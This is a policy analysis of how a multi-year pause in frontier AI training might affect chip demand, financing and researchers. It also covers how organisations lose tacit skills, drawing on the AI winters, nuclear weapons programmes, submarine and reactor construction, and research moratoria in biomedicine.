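The slowdowns of 2026 gave buyers almost no reason to cancel orders. OpenAI intended to resume training, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A supplier that read those statements would expect its customers back within months. Suppliers could not expect that if governments imposed a pause of several years, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't show how quickly they would cut back.

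A binding pause would also remove the substitution that Ives described, in which rivals that were still training could use any chips OpenAI did not want after it stopped a run. If everyone had to stop, those chips could go only to inference, and slower spending growth in the autumn suggests that customers might not take them up as fast as the higher growth rates of early 2026 imply.

Financing might be the first input to react. In November, investors drove up the cost of neocloud debt within weeks, although chip sales were at a record, rents had fallen by only about 10% and no government had restricted training. A binding pause would lower rents much further when lenders already had doubts about Nvidia's guarantees, making indebted owners more likely to have to sell early. But the 2026 sell-off had so many causes that it can't show how much a pause alone would add.

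Some clearer evidence should arrive in early 2027. Anthropic must decide in January whether to begin pretraining. Its right to cancel the SpaceXAI contract also begins early in the year, and Google has a similar right under its own contract. If Anthropic extended its delay and kept the capacity, that would be good evidence that a developer keeps its compute through a short pause. A cancellation would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have found cheaper chips in a falling market.

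## Where did AI researchers go during the AI winters, and how quickly did they return?

Most established AI researchers stayed in the field or moved to a neighbouring one during the AI winters, the periods when funding for AI fell away after high hopes. Companies and newcomers left much faster. Once funding began to recover, it returned within a year or two, but new experts took at least five years to train. The winters are the closest precedent within AI for how a pause might affect talent.

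### The cuts of the 1970s

American AI research in the 1960s depended on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any duty to deliver specific results, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities, barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs. The agency then attached more conditions to its grants.

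In the same year, the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a report on AI. He supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed attempts to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh, the report was meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. British support for AI is usually said to have collapsed afterwards, and funders elsewhere to have become more sceptical. Haigh considers the effect abroad unclear, because the American rules changed at the same time for a different reason.

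### Did the field shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that there was no "first AI winter", because the number of people interested in AI kept rising. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which had about 600 members in 1969, 1,241 in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its growth rose from about 19% a year before the Lighthill report to about 23% a year afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% over the same nine years.

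These figures are good evidence that AI was spreading, but they don't show how many people had research jobs, because a student who wanted SIGART's newsletter counted as much as a professor with a laboratory. Haigh gives no budgets and accepts that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, still places the first winter between the mid-1970s and 1980 but does not measure it.

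Both accounts can be right if the big laboratories lost money while AI spread to many smaller departments. The big laboratories are the better comparison for a pause. Haigh attributes their vulnerability to early AI's concentration in a few places, its need for expensive computers and its lack of commercial products. Frontier developers are also few and need even more expensive computers, but they have paying customers.

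### The collapse after 1987

Money returned in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules taken from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and said that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. New companies sold software for building expert systems, and others sold Lisp machines, workstations designed to run the programming language that most AI researchers used. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985.

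In 1984, at the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which startups failed, funders withdrew and everybody renamed their projects. Some people were already calling this scenario the "AI winter", after nuclear winter, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

Expert systems failed on cases outside their rules, and companies that had bought them to save on experts had to hire other experts to maintain the systems. DEC needed 59 technical staff for this by 1989. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook Lisp machines, and Lisp Machines Inc., one of the main manufacturers, went bankrupt in 1987. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving military vehicle.

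The accounts of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest society, show who left first. The table compares AAAI's income in 1989, from its audited statement, with its income in 1992, from the statement in AAAI (1993).

| Source of income | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tutorials | $671,549 | $245,746 | −63% |
| The society's magazine | $187,729 | $73,415 | −61% |
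| Conference exhibits | $515,600 | $273,000 | −47% |
| Main conference programme | $714,624 | $464,521 | −35% |
| Membership fees | $470,651 | $446,031 | −5% |

Companies paid for the exhibits and the magazine's advertising, and many newcomers took the tutorials. The conference figures exaggerate the fall because AAAI hosted the international conference in 1989 but only its national one in 1992. The magazine is a fairer comparison, and its income fell almost as much as tutorial income. Members mostly kept paying, although a change in fees could hide some losses. In March 1993 the treasurer reported that exhibit income had plummeted again as industry turned to other areas, and that membership had been falling for two years.

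Participation in AI societies and conferences kept falling long after the initial crash. AAAI had about 13,000 members in 1990 and just over 6,000 in 2009, according to History of Information's *Foundation of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence*. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By then people were attending about a dozen specialised conferences instead of two general ones, so AAAI's loss of members partly reflects a move to other societies.

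Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other areas in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students and recent graduates. The winter therefore reduced the supply of future experts more than the number of existing ones.

The AI winter of the late 1980s and early 1990s was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily during those years. A pause in only some countries could likewise leave researchers with somewhere else to go.

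### New names for the same work

AAAI elected its first 74 Fellows in 1990, three years after the collapse began. AAAI's magazine lists 53 at universities, 14 at companies and five at research institutes or consortia. One had died and another had no listed employer. Voters chose Fellows for their distinction in AI, so the list leaves out anyone who had left the field, but it confirms that most leading researchers had jobs that did not depend on the boom.

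Some researchers changed jobs as funding shifted. Peter Hart worked on a robot at the research institute SRI until ARPA's funding ran out in the 1970s. He then built expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and in 1983 co-founded an expert-system company. Richard Fikes, who had also worked on SRI's robot, was at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in 1990 and later became a researcher at Stanford. Others left AI for good. Terry Winograd became famous for a 1971 program that could discuss a simulated table of blocks, but he came to criticise that work and turned to the design of software for people.

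Many of the techniques survived as parts of other products. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies added rule-based processing to their software. In the 1990s, companies sold much the same idea under the name "business logic", and rules also became central to network security. Researchers wrote proposals about "decision support" or "optimization" to avoid the term AI.

Speech recognition flourished, but IBM did not regard its work on it as AI, although ARPA had classed its own speech programme as AI. In the 1970s an IBM group led by Fred Jelinek stopped trying to write down the rules of language and instead used large collections of text to estimate which words were likely to follow one another. By about 1992 natural language processing researchers had largely adopted statistical methods. Two members of IBM's language group, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, left in 1993 for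 the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies and later ran it. Their research was succeeding when they left, so falling budgets were not the only reason people moved.

In robotics, Rodney Brooks of MIT argued for machines that react directly to their surroundings instead of planning every action in advance. A company he and his students founded had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s. After DARPA cancelled its vehicle project, a group at Carnegie Mellon University continued some of that work on self-driving cars.

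### Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh

Michie's laboratory had built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. After the Lighthill report, the laboratory lost its central place in British AI. The university reorganised the work and left Michie with a small separate unit, while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence continued the work under other people.

At least five of the 1990 Fellows had worked or studied at Edinburgh in the early 1970s, and only one, Alan Bundy, was still there. Michie was at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which he had helped found in 1983. Robin Popplestone, who had helped build Freddy, was in Massachusetts, Patrick Hayes was in California and Geoffrey Hinton was in Toronto. All five still worked on AI, but three had left Britain. Hinton had been a student, and some of the others might have moved anyway. Popplestone, for example, stayed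 until the 1980s.

The group's knowledge spread even when its budget shrank. In the late 1970s Michie set a chess problem that led the Australian researcher Ross Quinlan to develop ID3, an influential method for learning rules from examples. Robert Kowalski, who had worked on logic at Edinburgh, moved to Imperial College London. His work contributed to Prolog, a logic-based programming language, and Edinburgh researchers later wrote a fast version of it.

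Japan's government then chose logic programming as a basis for its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers. Fear of Japanese competition led Britain to start its own programme, Alvey, in 1983. British funding returned after about ten years, partly because Japan had found a use for British research.

### Neural networks from *Perceptrons* to 2012

Neural networks, the basis of today's models, had a longer winter than the rest of AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images by adjusting 512 weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a network with only one layer of weights could not learn certain simple patterns, such as responding only when exactly one of two inputs was on. Extra layers removed the limit, but researchers did not yet have a widely accepted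 way to train multilayer networks.

Leaders of AI also pushed neural networks out of the field. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, recalls that early AI researchers established themselves by "vigorously attacking and excluding" rival approaches, including neural networks and even probability theory. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich used two sentences to dismiss networks that learned from a random start.

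Neural network research continued in other departments. Many engineers called their subject pattern recognition, and psychologists used networks to model the brain. Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a clear demonstration of backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how to change the weights in every layer. In 1988 Hinton and Rich both joined AAAI's council, according to its minutes.

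The recovery after 1986 was partial. Bell Labs researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, applied neural networks to handwritten digits, and in 1996 their technology went into machines that read cheques. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s because they needed more data and computing power than most researchers had. Small groups carried on, led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland.

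In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme led by Hinton that brought together LeCun, Bengio and others. The programme was small, but it gave a scattered group regular meetings and some money when few other funders were interested.

Their experience became valuable as soon as computers were fast enough. In 2009 Hinton and two students took neural networks to Microsoft and within months matched a speech system that the company had developed for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained a network called AlexNet on graphics processors and easily won a major image-recognition contest against programs that specialists had refined for years.

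The neural-network researchers are the best evidence that a small core can preserve a field's skills for decades. However, they preserved those skills by using them, which they could do cheaply.

### How fast money, students and experts came back

In 1983 DARPA returned to AI on a large scale, and by the following year companies were competing for anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience. Haigh reports that the shortage of specialists drove up wages, which helped make expert systems too expensive for most companies. Funding had returned faster than universities could train people, and many of the new projects failed because they lacked staff who could maintain them.

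The return after 2012 went better, partly because students had come back first. The AI Index (2017), an annual collection of data on the field, found that academic publishing and enrolment drove growth from 2000, and that investors began to take notice around 2010 and accounted for most of the increase by 2013. Enrolment in Stanford's introductory AI course had grown elevenfold since 1996.

Attendance at NeurIPS, the main conference for neural networks, then rose quickly. infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) puts expected attendance for 2019 at 13,500, up more than 800% since 2012. That implies at most 1,500 people in 2012 and growth of about 37% a year. Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017) counts more than 8,000 registrations in 2017, so even if everyone from 2012 had come back that year,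 they would have made up less than a fifth of the total. Attendance across the large AI conferences grew more slowly, at 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, so some of the rise at NeurIPS was people moving from other parts of AI.

The field therefore recovered mainly by recruiting new people, and the experts who had stayed were important because they could teach the newcomers. Suppose 100 experts remain when the money returns, each takes on two new doctoral students a year, and a doctorate takes five years. The first students would graduate after five years, and there would be 500 experts after six. If only 50 experts had remained, reaching 500 would take nine years. The example leaves out students already in training, graduates who begin to teach, and people who switch from physics or other areas of computing and learn on the job, all of which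 would shorten both times. But losing half the teachers would still delay the recovery by years.

The boom in the late 2010s roughly fits a five-year lag, since students finishing in 2017 or 2018 could have started after AlexNet. Companies recruited researchers already in the field before those students finished. In 2013, Google bought the small company that Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and Facebook hired LeCun later that year.

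### A pause on a field that is succeeding

The winters followed disappointment with AI, whereas a pause would stop work that companies and investors want to continue. An expert-system engineer in 1990 had little reason to expect the old jobs back, but a researcher who expected training to resume after a pause could wait for it. Developers would also still earn money from their existing models and need skilled people to run them. People would therefore probably stay closer to the field than they did after 1987.

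Established researchers did not all leave at once during the AI winters, which is another reason to expect less damage from a short pause. Three years after 1989, AAAI's membership fees had fallen by only 5%, and conference attendance took about 13 years to reach its lowest point. The full length of the winters is therefore a poor guide to a pause of one or two years. How today's researchers would react also depends on the other jobs open to them, which pay far better than the alternatives did in 1990.

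A pause could be worse than the winters in one respect. During the winters, funders abandoned neural networks, but researchers were still free to study them and could test their ideas on an ordinary university computer. A broad pause would forbid frontier experiments even to people with salaries and chips. Training a frontier model also takes large teams and many thousands of accelerators, so a few enthusiasts with a small grant could not keep the necessary skills in practice. The winters provide no measurements of how fast such teams would lose those skills.

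The winters also changed what researchers worked on. Haigh argues that AI became more varied once people lost faith in rule-based systems, which helped work on both probability and neural networks. If a pause allowed small experiments, some researchers would probably look for methods that need less compute. They could then return to frontier training with better algorithms, though out of practice with the largest runs.

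## How fast do organisations forget how to build complex things?

Factories that cut production lose between a third and a half of their accumulated experience in a year, according to the better estimates. Governments and companies have usually recovered abilities they let lapse, but it often took years. The evidence comes from work on warheads, submarines, reactors, ships and aircraft that stopped or slowed for long enough to reveal the loss of skill.

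### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether the world could forget how to make an atomic bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in a document, from tacit knowledge, some of which may be impossible to write down (both definitions are quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work together, so it can disappear when they retire.

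The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had enough uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated, as two sociologists recount in The Independent.

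MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, who described their computer simulations as approximations. Designers learned when to trust a simulation by comparing its predictions with the results of real tests, often over many years and alongside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat part of the original invention instead of copying it.

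Part of their evidence is that countries with good information about earlier bombs still took years to build their own. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies in 1945 and tested a copy in 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947 and tested one in 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But both countries also had to build reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium, which would have taken years even for a team that knew the design perfectly. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists requirements beyond design knowledge, including fissile material, money and institutions able to run a huge construction project.

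A stronger objection comes from an American experiment in the 1960s, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to build the bomb, so the experiment provides little evidence about manufacturing. It does suggest that capable newcomers can reinvent a basic design fairly quickly, though an advanced warhead would be harder.

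The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its laboratories have had to preserve their scientists' judgement without the tests that used to develop it. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories trained new scientists on simulations and had to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s. They have kept enough skill to maintain existing warheads, which is a smaller task than designing new ones.

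A policy can also aim to make organisations forget. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Some supporters of a long AI pause might welcome a similar loss, while a government that planned to resume training would have to pay to prevent it.

### Fogbank and plutonium pits

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and then dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO,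 which audits the government for Congress.

The NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The NNSA reported successful production from spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

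The problems cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on developing a substitute material. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas on standby for a year, which included maintaining the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads.

A 2009 article in Los Alamos' Nuclear Weapons Journal, cited in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, traced the faulty batches to modern cleaning, which removed too much of an impurity found in the original raw material. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records or more interviews with retired staff might not have revealed the cause.

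GAO blames the delay on poor management of a known risk. The NNSA paused work on the pilot line when it moved the money elsewhere, and it dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. The new plant's one-year delay almost exactly matches the warhead's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore rejects the view that the episode proves a loss of expertise. Poor management probably does explain the length of the delay, but the risk existed only because the people and the plant had gone.

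By contrast, the records for making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, survived. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 pits a year until 1989. Its staff documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says it still uses those records. Even so, Los Alamos did not deliver a pit that restored the country's ability to make them until April 2003, according to its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*.

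Making plutonium pits in quantity proved harder still. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production* reported in 2015 that the United States had made only 29 pits for the stockpile since 1989, and that Los Alamos had never made more than 11 in a year. Much of the limit is physical. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production*, a plant needs enough floor space and permission to hold enough plutonium, and the government proposed several larger factories but completed none. For many years it also had little need for new pits. Records and a small team can therefore preserve a method for decades, but not the capacity to use it on a large scale.

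Rebuilding that capacity is still difficult. The NNSA now has 28 large construction projects worth at least $30 billion, and 17 of them face problems such as higher costs, delays, redesigns or halts, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

### Britain's gap between submarines

Britain designed its Vanguard nuclear submarines in the 1980s and did not begin detailed design of the next class, Astute, until 1997. Employment at Barrow, the only yard still building them, fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. By 2009 the Astute contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, and the first boat was 57 months late. These figures come from a 2011 RAND study for Britain's Ministry of Defence.

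Barrow had stayed busy building amphibious ships and an oil tanker for the navy, but these were much simpler than a nuclear submarine, and they took designers away from Astute. Engineers who spent a pause serving existing AI models might likewise keep working but fall out of practice at the hardest part of their former work.

The gap affected each stage of the programme. Many suppliers had left the industry, so the yard could not buy parts from older submarine designs that it had planned to reuse. Workers no longer knew in detail how to sequence construction, and the yard had not tested a new submarine for about ten years. Soon after the launch in 2007, an oil pump failure damaged two turbine generators.

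In 2003 the ministry brought in Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer construction methods. One of them later ran the whole project. The United States had these experts to lend partly because it had gone ahead with its own new class, Seawolf, after the Cold War. If only one country paused frontier AI training, its developers might later borrow experts from abroad in the same way, but after a worldwide pause every developer would be out of practice.

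RAND also gives reasons for the overrun that had little to do with forgetting. The ministry agreed a price of £2.4 billion, below its own estimate, and cut the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. It gave responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and reduced its own staff at the yard from 50 to four. The company expected new design software to save money, but it added to costs. Construction began with very little of the design complete, which led to expensive rework. A team with recent experience might have spotted several of these mistakes, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of lost experience.

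The study advises planning for the cost of rebuilding skills, since some gaps are unavoidable. *How to Build a Better Submarine* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2012) recommends documenting lessons and using them on the next design, because design and management skills otherwise fade.

### Reactors after a long gap

Western countries almost stopped building nuclear reactors after the 1980s, and their first new projects ran far over budget. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 cost about €11 billion against a planned €3 billion. France's Flamanville 3 was expected to cost €3.3 billion and reached about €13 billion before financing costs. The two new reactors at Vogtle in the United States cost more than $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion.

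China built both of the same designs at about the same time, without a long gap in construction, which allows a rough comparison.

| Reactor | Design | Years since the country last started a reactor | Years from first concrete to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | About 30 | 17.7 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | About 17 | 17.0 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | Under 2 | 9.1 |
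| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | About 35 | 10.4 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | Under 2 | 9.4 |

The developers had planned to finish each of them in roughly three to five years, so a new design seems to add about four or five years even for an industry that builds reactors continuously. Europe's EPRs took about eight years longer than China's, but Vogtle 3 took only a year longer than Sanmen 1. Vogtle's builders could learn from Sanmen, which started four years earlier, while Taishan's could learn from the two European projects. Wages, regulators and contracts also differed, so we can't attribute the whole European difference to lost skill.

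A 2019 French government review by the industrialist Jean-Martin Folz listed lost skills among the causes of Flamanville's trouble, along with an unrealistic first estimate, weak project management and the complexity of the EPR. Poor welds in the main steam pipes, some in places that were very hard to reach, delayed the plant by years. Welding is a typical tacit skill because a written procedure is not enough to make someone a good welder.

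Regulation is another explanation. After the AP1000 was first approved, American rules changed to require protection against an aircraft crash, so engineers had to redesign its outer building. Regulators that have not supervised a new reactor for decades may also be out of practice. But American reactor costs rose several-fold during the 1970s and 1980s, while companies were building dozens of plants. A gap in construction cannot explain that rise, much of which probably came from stricter safety rules and falling productivity on building sites.

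South Korea is the usual example of continuous building. From the 1970s it regularly started new reactors, repeated standard designs and typically finished each reactor in about five years. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that its costs fell over several decades, although critics objected that the figures came from the national utility and were not independently audited. Shin Kori 3, its first reactor of a larger design, took about eight years, partly because suppliers had faked safety certificates for cables. Continuous practice seems to help most when a country builds the same thing repeatedly. AI developers change their models and methods with every generation, so they may have less such experience to lose.

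### Japan's idle reactors

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan stopped running its reactors but kept most of the plants and their staff. The first reactor to restart under the new safety rules, Sendai 1, did so in August 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Most of these were plants that their owners had kept and intended to use again, unlike the closed American reactors that owners are reviving to power data centres.

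The crews trained on simulators, but some experienced operators retired, and recruits joined who had never run a working reactor. Several small faults followed restarts. Takahama 4 shut down automatically three days after its restart in February 2016 because of an alarm setting. Onagawa 2 restarted in October 2024 after more than 13 years, stopped within a week when a measuring device got stuck, and started again about ten days later. These faults involved equipment and settings, so they don't prove that operators had forgotten how to do their jobs.

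Safety reviews, upgrades, lawsuits and local opposition kept the reactors idle for years, while faults after a restart usually delayed them by days or weeks. An organisation that keeps its plant and trains its staff can apparently return to a familiar task quickly even after a decade, but building something new after that long is much harder, judging by the submarines and European reactors.

### Measured rates of forgetting

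Economists measure forgetting with the learning curve, which describes how the work needed per unit falls as a factory makes more units. On an 80% curve, every doubling of experience cuts the hours per unit by 20%. The simplest version counts everything the factory has ever made as experience. To account for forgetting, economists shrink the stock of experience each month before adding that month's output.

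The retention rate, *λ*, is the share of experience that survives a month without new production, so the share left after *t* such months is *λ*^*t*. Researchers estimate *λ* by finding the value that best explains how hours per unit change when output rises and falls.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that the yards lost about 25% of their production experience a month, which would leave 3% after a year. Thompson (2007) used better records from the same programme and found a loss of about 3.6% to 5.7% a month. These estimates are sensitive to data on what the yards were making, because a yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more labour hours, which can look like forgetting.

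*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) examined Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Deliveries fell from about 40 a year in the mid-1970s to fewer than ten in 1978, and each aircraft began to take more labour to build even though Lockheed had built many more by then. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its production experience each month. Lockheed had laid off workers, and some of those who remained moved to unfamiliar jobs.

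| Estimate | Monthly retention | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships | 75% | 3% | Almost none | None |
| Thompson, ships (faster loss) | 94.3% | 49% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Benkard, aircraft | 96% | 61% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Thompson, ships (slower loss) | 96.4% | 64% | 27% | 1.2% |

Thompson's and Benkard's estimates agree quite well, although they come from different industries. Argote and colleagues' estimate is hard to believe for a complete stop, since it implies almost none of the knowledge would survive one year.

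Losing experience raises costs by less than the percentages suggest. On an 80% curve, hours per unit are proportional to experience raised to the power −0.32. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, hours would be 17% higher after one year and 60% higher after three. The formula gives nearly five times as many hours after ten years, but the true figure can't be worse than starting from nothing, and a yard that had built 100 ships would have needed about 4.4 times as many hours for its first ship as for its hundredth.

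The same calculation applies to recovery. If a factory had been producing steadily for years, stopped for three years and then returned to its old rate, it would restart with 23% of its earlier experience. It would reach 53% after one year and 82% after three, when hours per unit would be about 7% above normal. After a one-year stop, it would be back to 76% within a year of restarting. In this model, a factory regains lost experience by doing the work again, and the delay in recovering skill is roughly as long as the stop.

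These rates come from factories that kept producing, so applying them to a complete halt is an extrapolation. They also combine the effects of workers' skills, organisational routines and staff turnover. AI teams that stayed together and ran smaller experiments during a pause should forget more slowly than the table suggests. A small team that trains one very large model a year is also quite unlike a shipyard, and some of its knowledge is in code and logs that remain when people leave.

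### Lost people and lost suppliers

People's skills usually return faster than supplier firms do, provided that some experts remain or a company can borrow them. In the clearest example, the NNSA took about six years, from 2000 to 2006, to plan, build and open a new Fogbank plant, and then about two years to make the material properly. Los Alamos made an acceptable plutonium pit 14 years after Rocky Flats stopped production, but the United States still had no large pit factory decades later.

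Suppliers are slow to return because they need equipment, qualified staff, safety approval and enough expected orders to repay the investment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, counted about 400 American firms with the main certificate for making nuclear parts in the early 1980s and fewer than 80 by 2008. Vogtle's contractors had trouble with large prefabricated sections from a new factory in Louisiana. The world's reactor builders relied heavily on one Japanese company for the largest steel forgings.

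Losing suppliers matters less when others survive abroad. A few firms can also supply most of the materials, as in the Astute programme, where ten vendors provided 70% of the submarines' materials by value. In 2006, the ministry and the shipbuilder began meeting the main suppliers every quarter to discuss future orders and common problems.

During an AI pause, chipmakers would still make chips for phones, ordinary servers and inference, so most suppliers would have a better chance of surviving than Britain's submarine vendors did. Firms that depend on very large training clusters, such as makers of specialised networking equipment, would be at greater risk. The companies that employ training teams would probably survive, but a ban on frontier training would remove the practice that keeps those teams' skills current.

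Governments could pay to slow that loss. Keeping Pantex ready for a year cost $24 million, which covered an open plant and technicians who could begin work when the material arrived. A paused AI developer could similarly pay its training team to rehearse on permitted small runs, maintain the software and record why each step works. Fogbank suggests that recording the reasons would be hardest, because the team might not know which steps mattered.

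## What did moratoria in biomedical research do to scientists and funding?

Moratoria in biomedical research slowed particular experiments but rarely emptied a field. Most stopped only some kinds of work or one source of funding, so scientists switched to permitted research, found other funders or waited. They are the closest cases to an AI pause in that a rule held back research scientists still wanted to do, whereas the AI winters came when funders lost faith. Gene therapy faced no general ban after 1999, but investors and researchers lost confidence in it and recovery took more than a decade.

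### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Recombinant DNA technology joins DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone the experiments it thought most dangerous. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Other genetic research continued.

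The committee published its appeal in July 1974. In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, over some opposition, that the work could resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for most recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* concludes that the moratorium "slowed progress briefly" but does not count the projects that stopped.

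Commercial interest in recombinant DNA grew throughout this period. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and Genentech scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978.

The restrictions lasted longer than the moratorium. NIH's 1976 guidelines still banned some tumour-virus experiments, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard for several months. In 1978 a Harvard group took its human insulin experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, which avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin genes chemically, produced human insulin first.

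The controversy also took up scientists' time. By 1977 Berg had hardly any time left for research, according to Distillations. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

### American limits on stem-cell funding, 2001–2009

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but extracting them destroys an embryo. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, with money from the company Geron. The Clinton administration then invited applications for federal grants, but the Bush administration put them on hold. On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for this research to stocks of cells, known as cell lines, that already existed.

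The policy had no end date and lasted until March 2009. It put no limits on private or state money, though scientists who also had federal grants had to do the restricted work in a separate laboratory. Federal funding for the permitted research grew from about $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in 2008. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them much less useful for developing treatments.

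In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 important early papers on embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for RNA interference (a way of switching off genes), which became prominent at about the same time and faced no such restriction.

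Suppose American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year building on the discovery of RNA interference and 100 building on the stem cell discovery. Later, both groups publish 300 a year on RNA interference, and foreign scientists also publish 300 on stem cells. The comparison then predicts 300 American stem cell papers. If Americans publish only 123, their output is 59% below the prediction, although it has grown by 23%.

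| Years | American output compared with the predicted level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% |
| 2002–03 | −59% |
| 2004–07 | −29% |

The shortfall was largest in 2003, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. Researchers at the top 25 American universities lost about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. Those at other American institutions lost 46% and recovered only partly.

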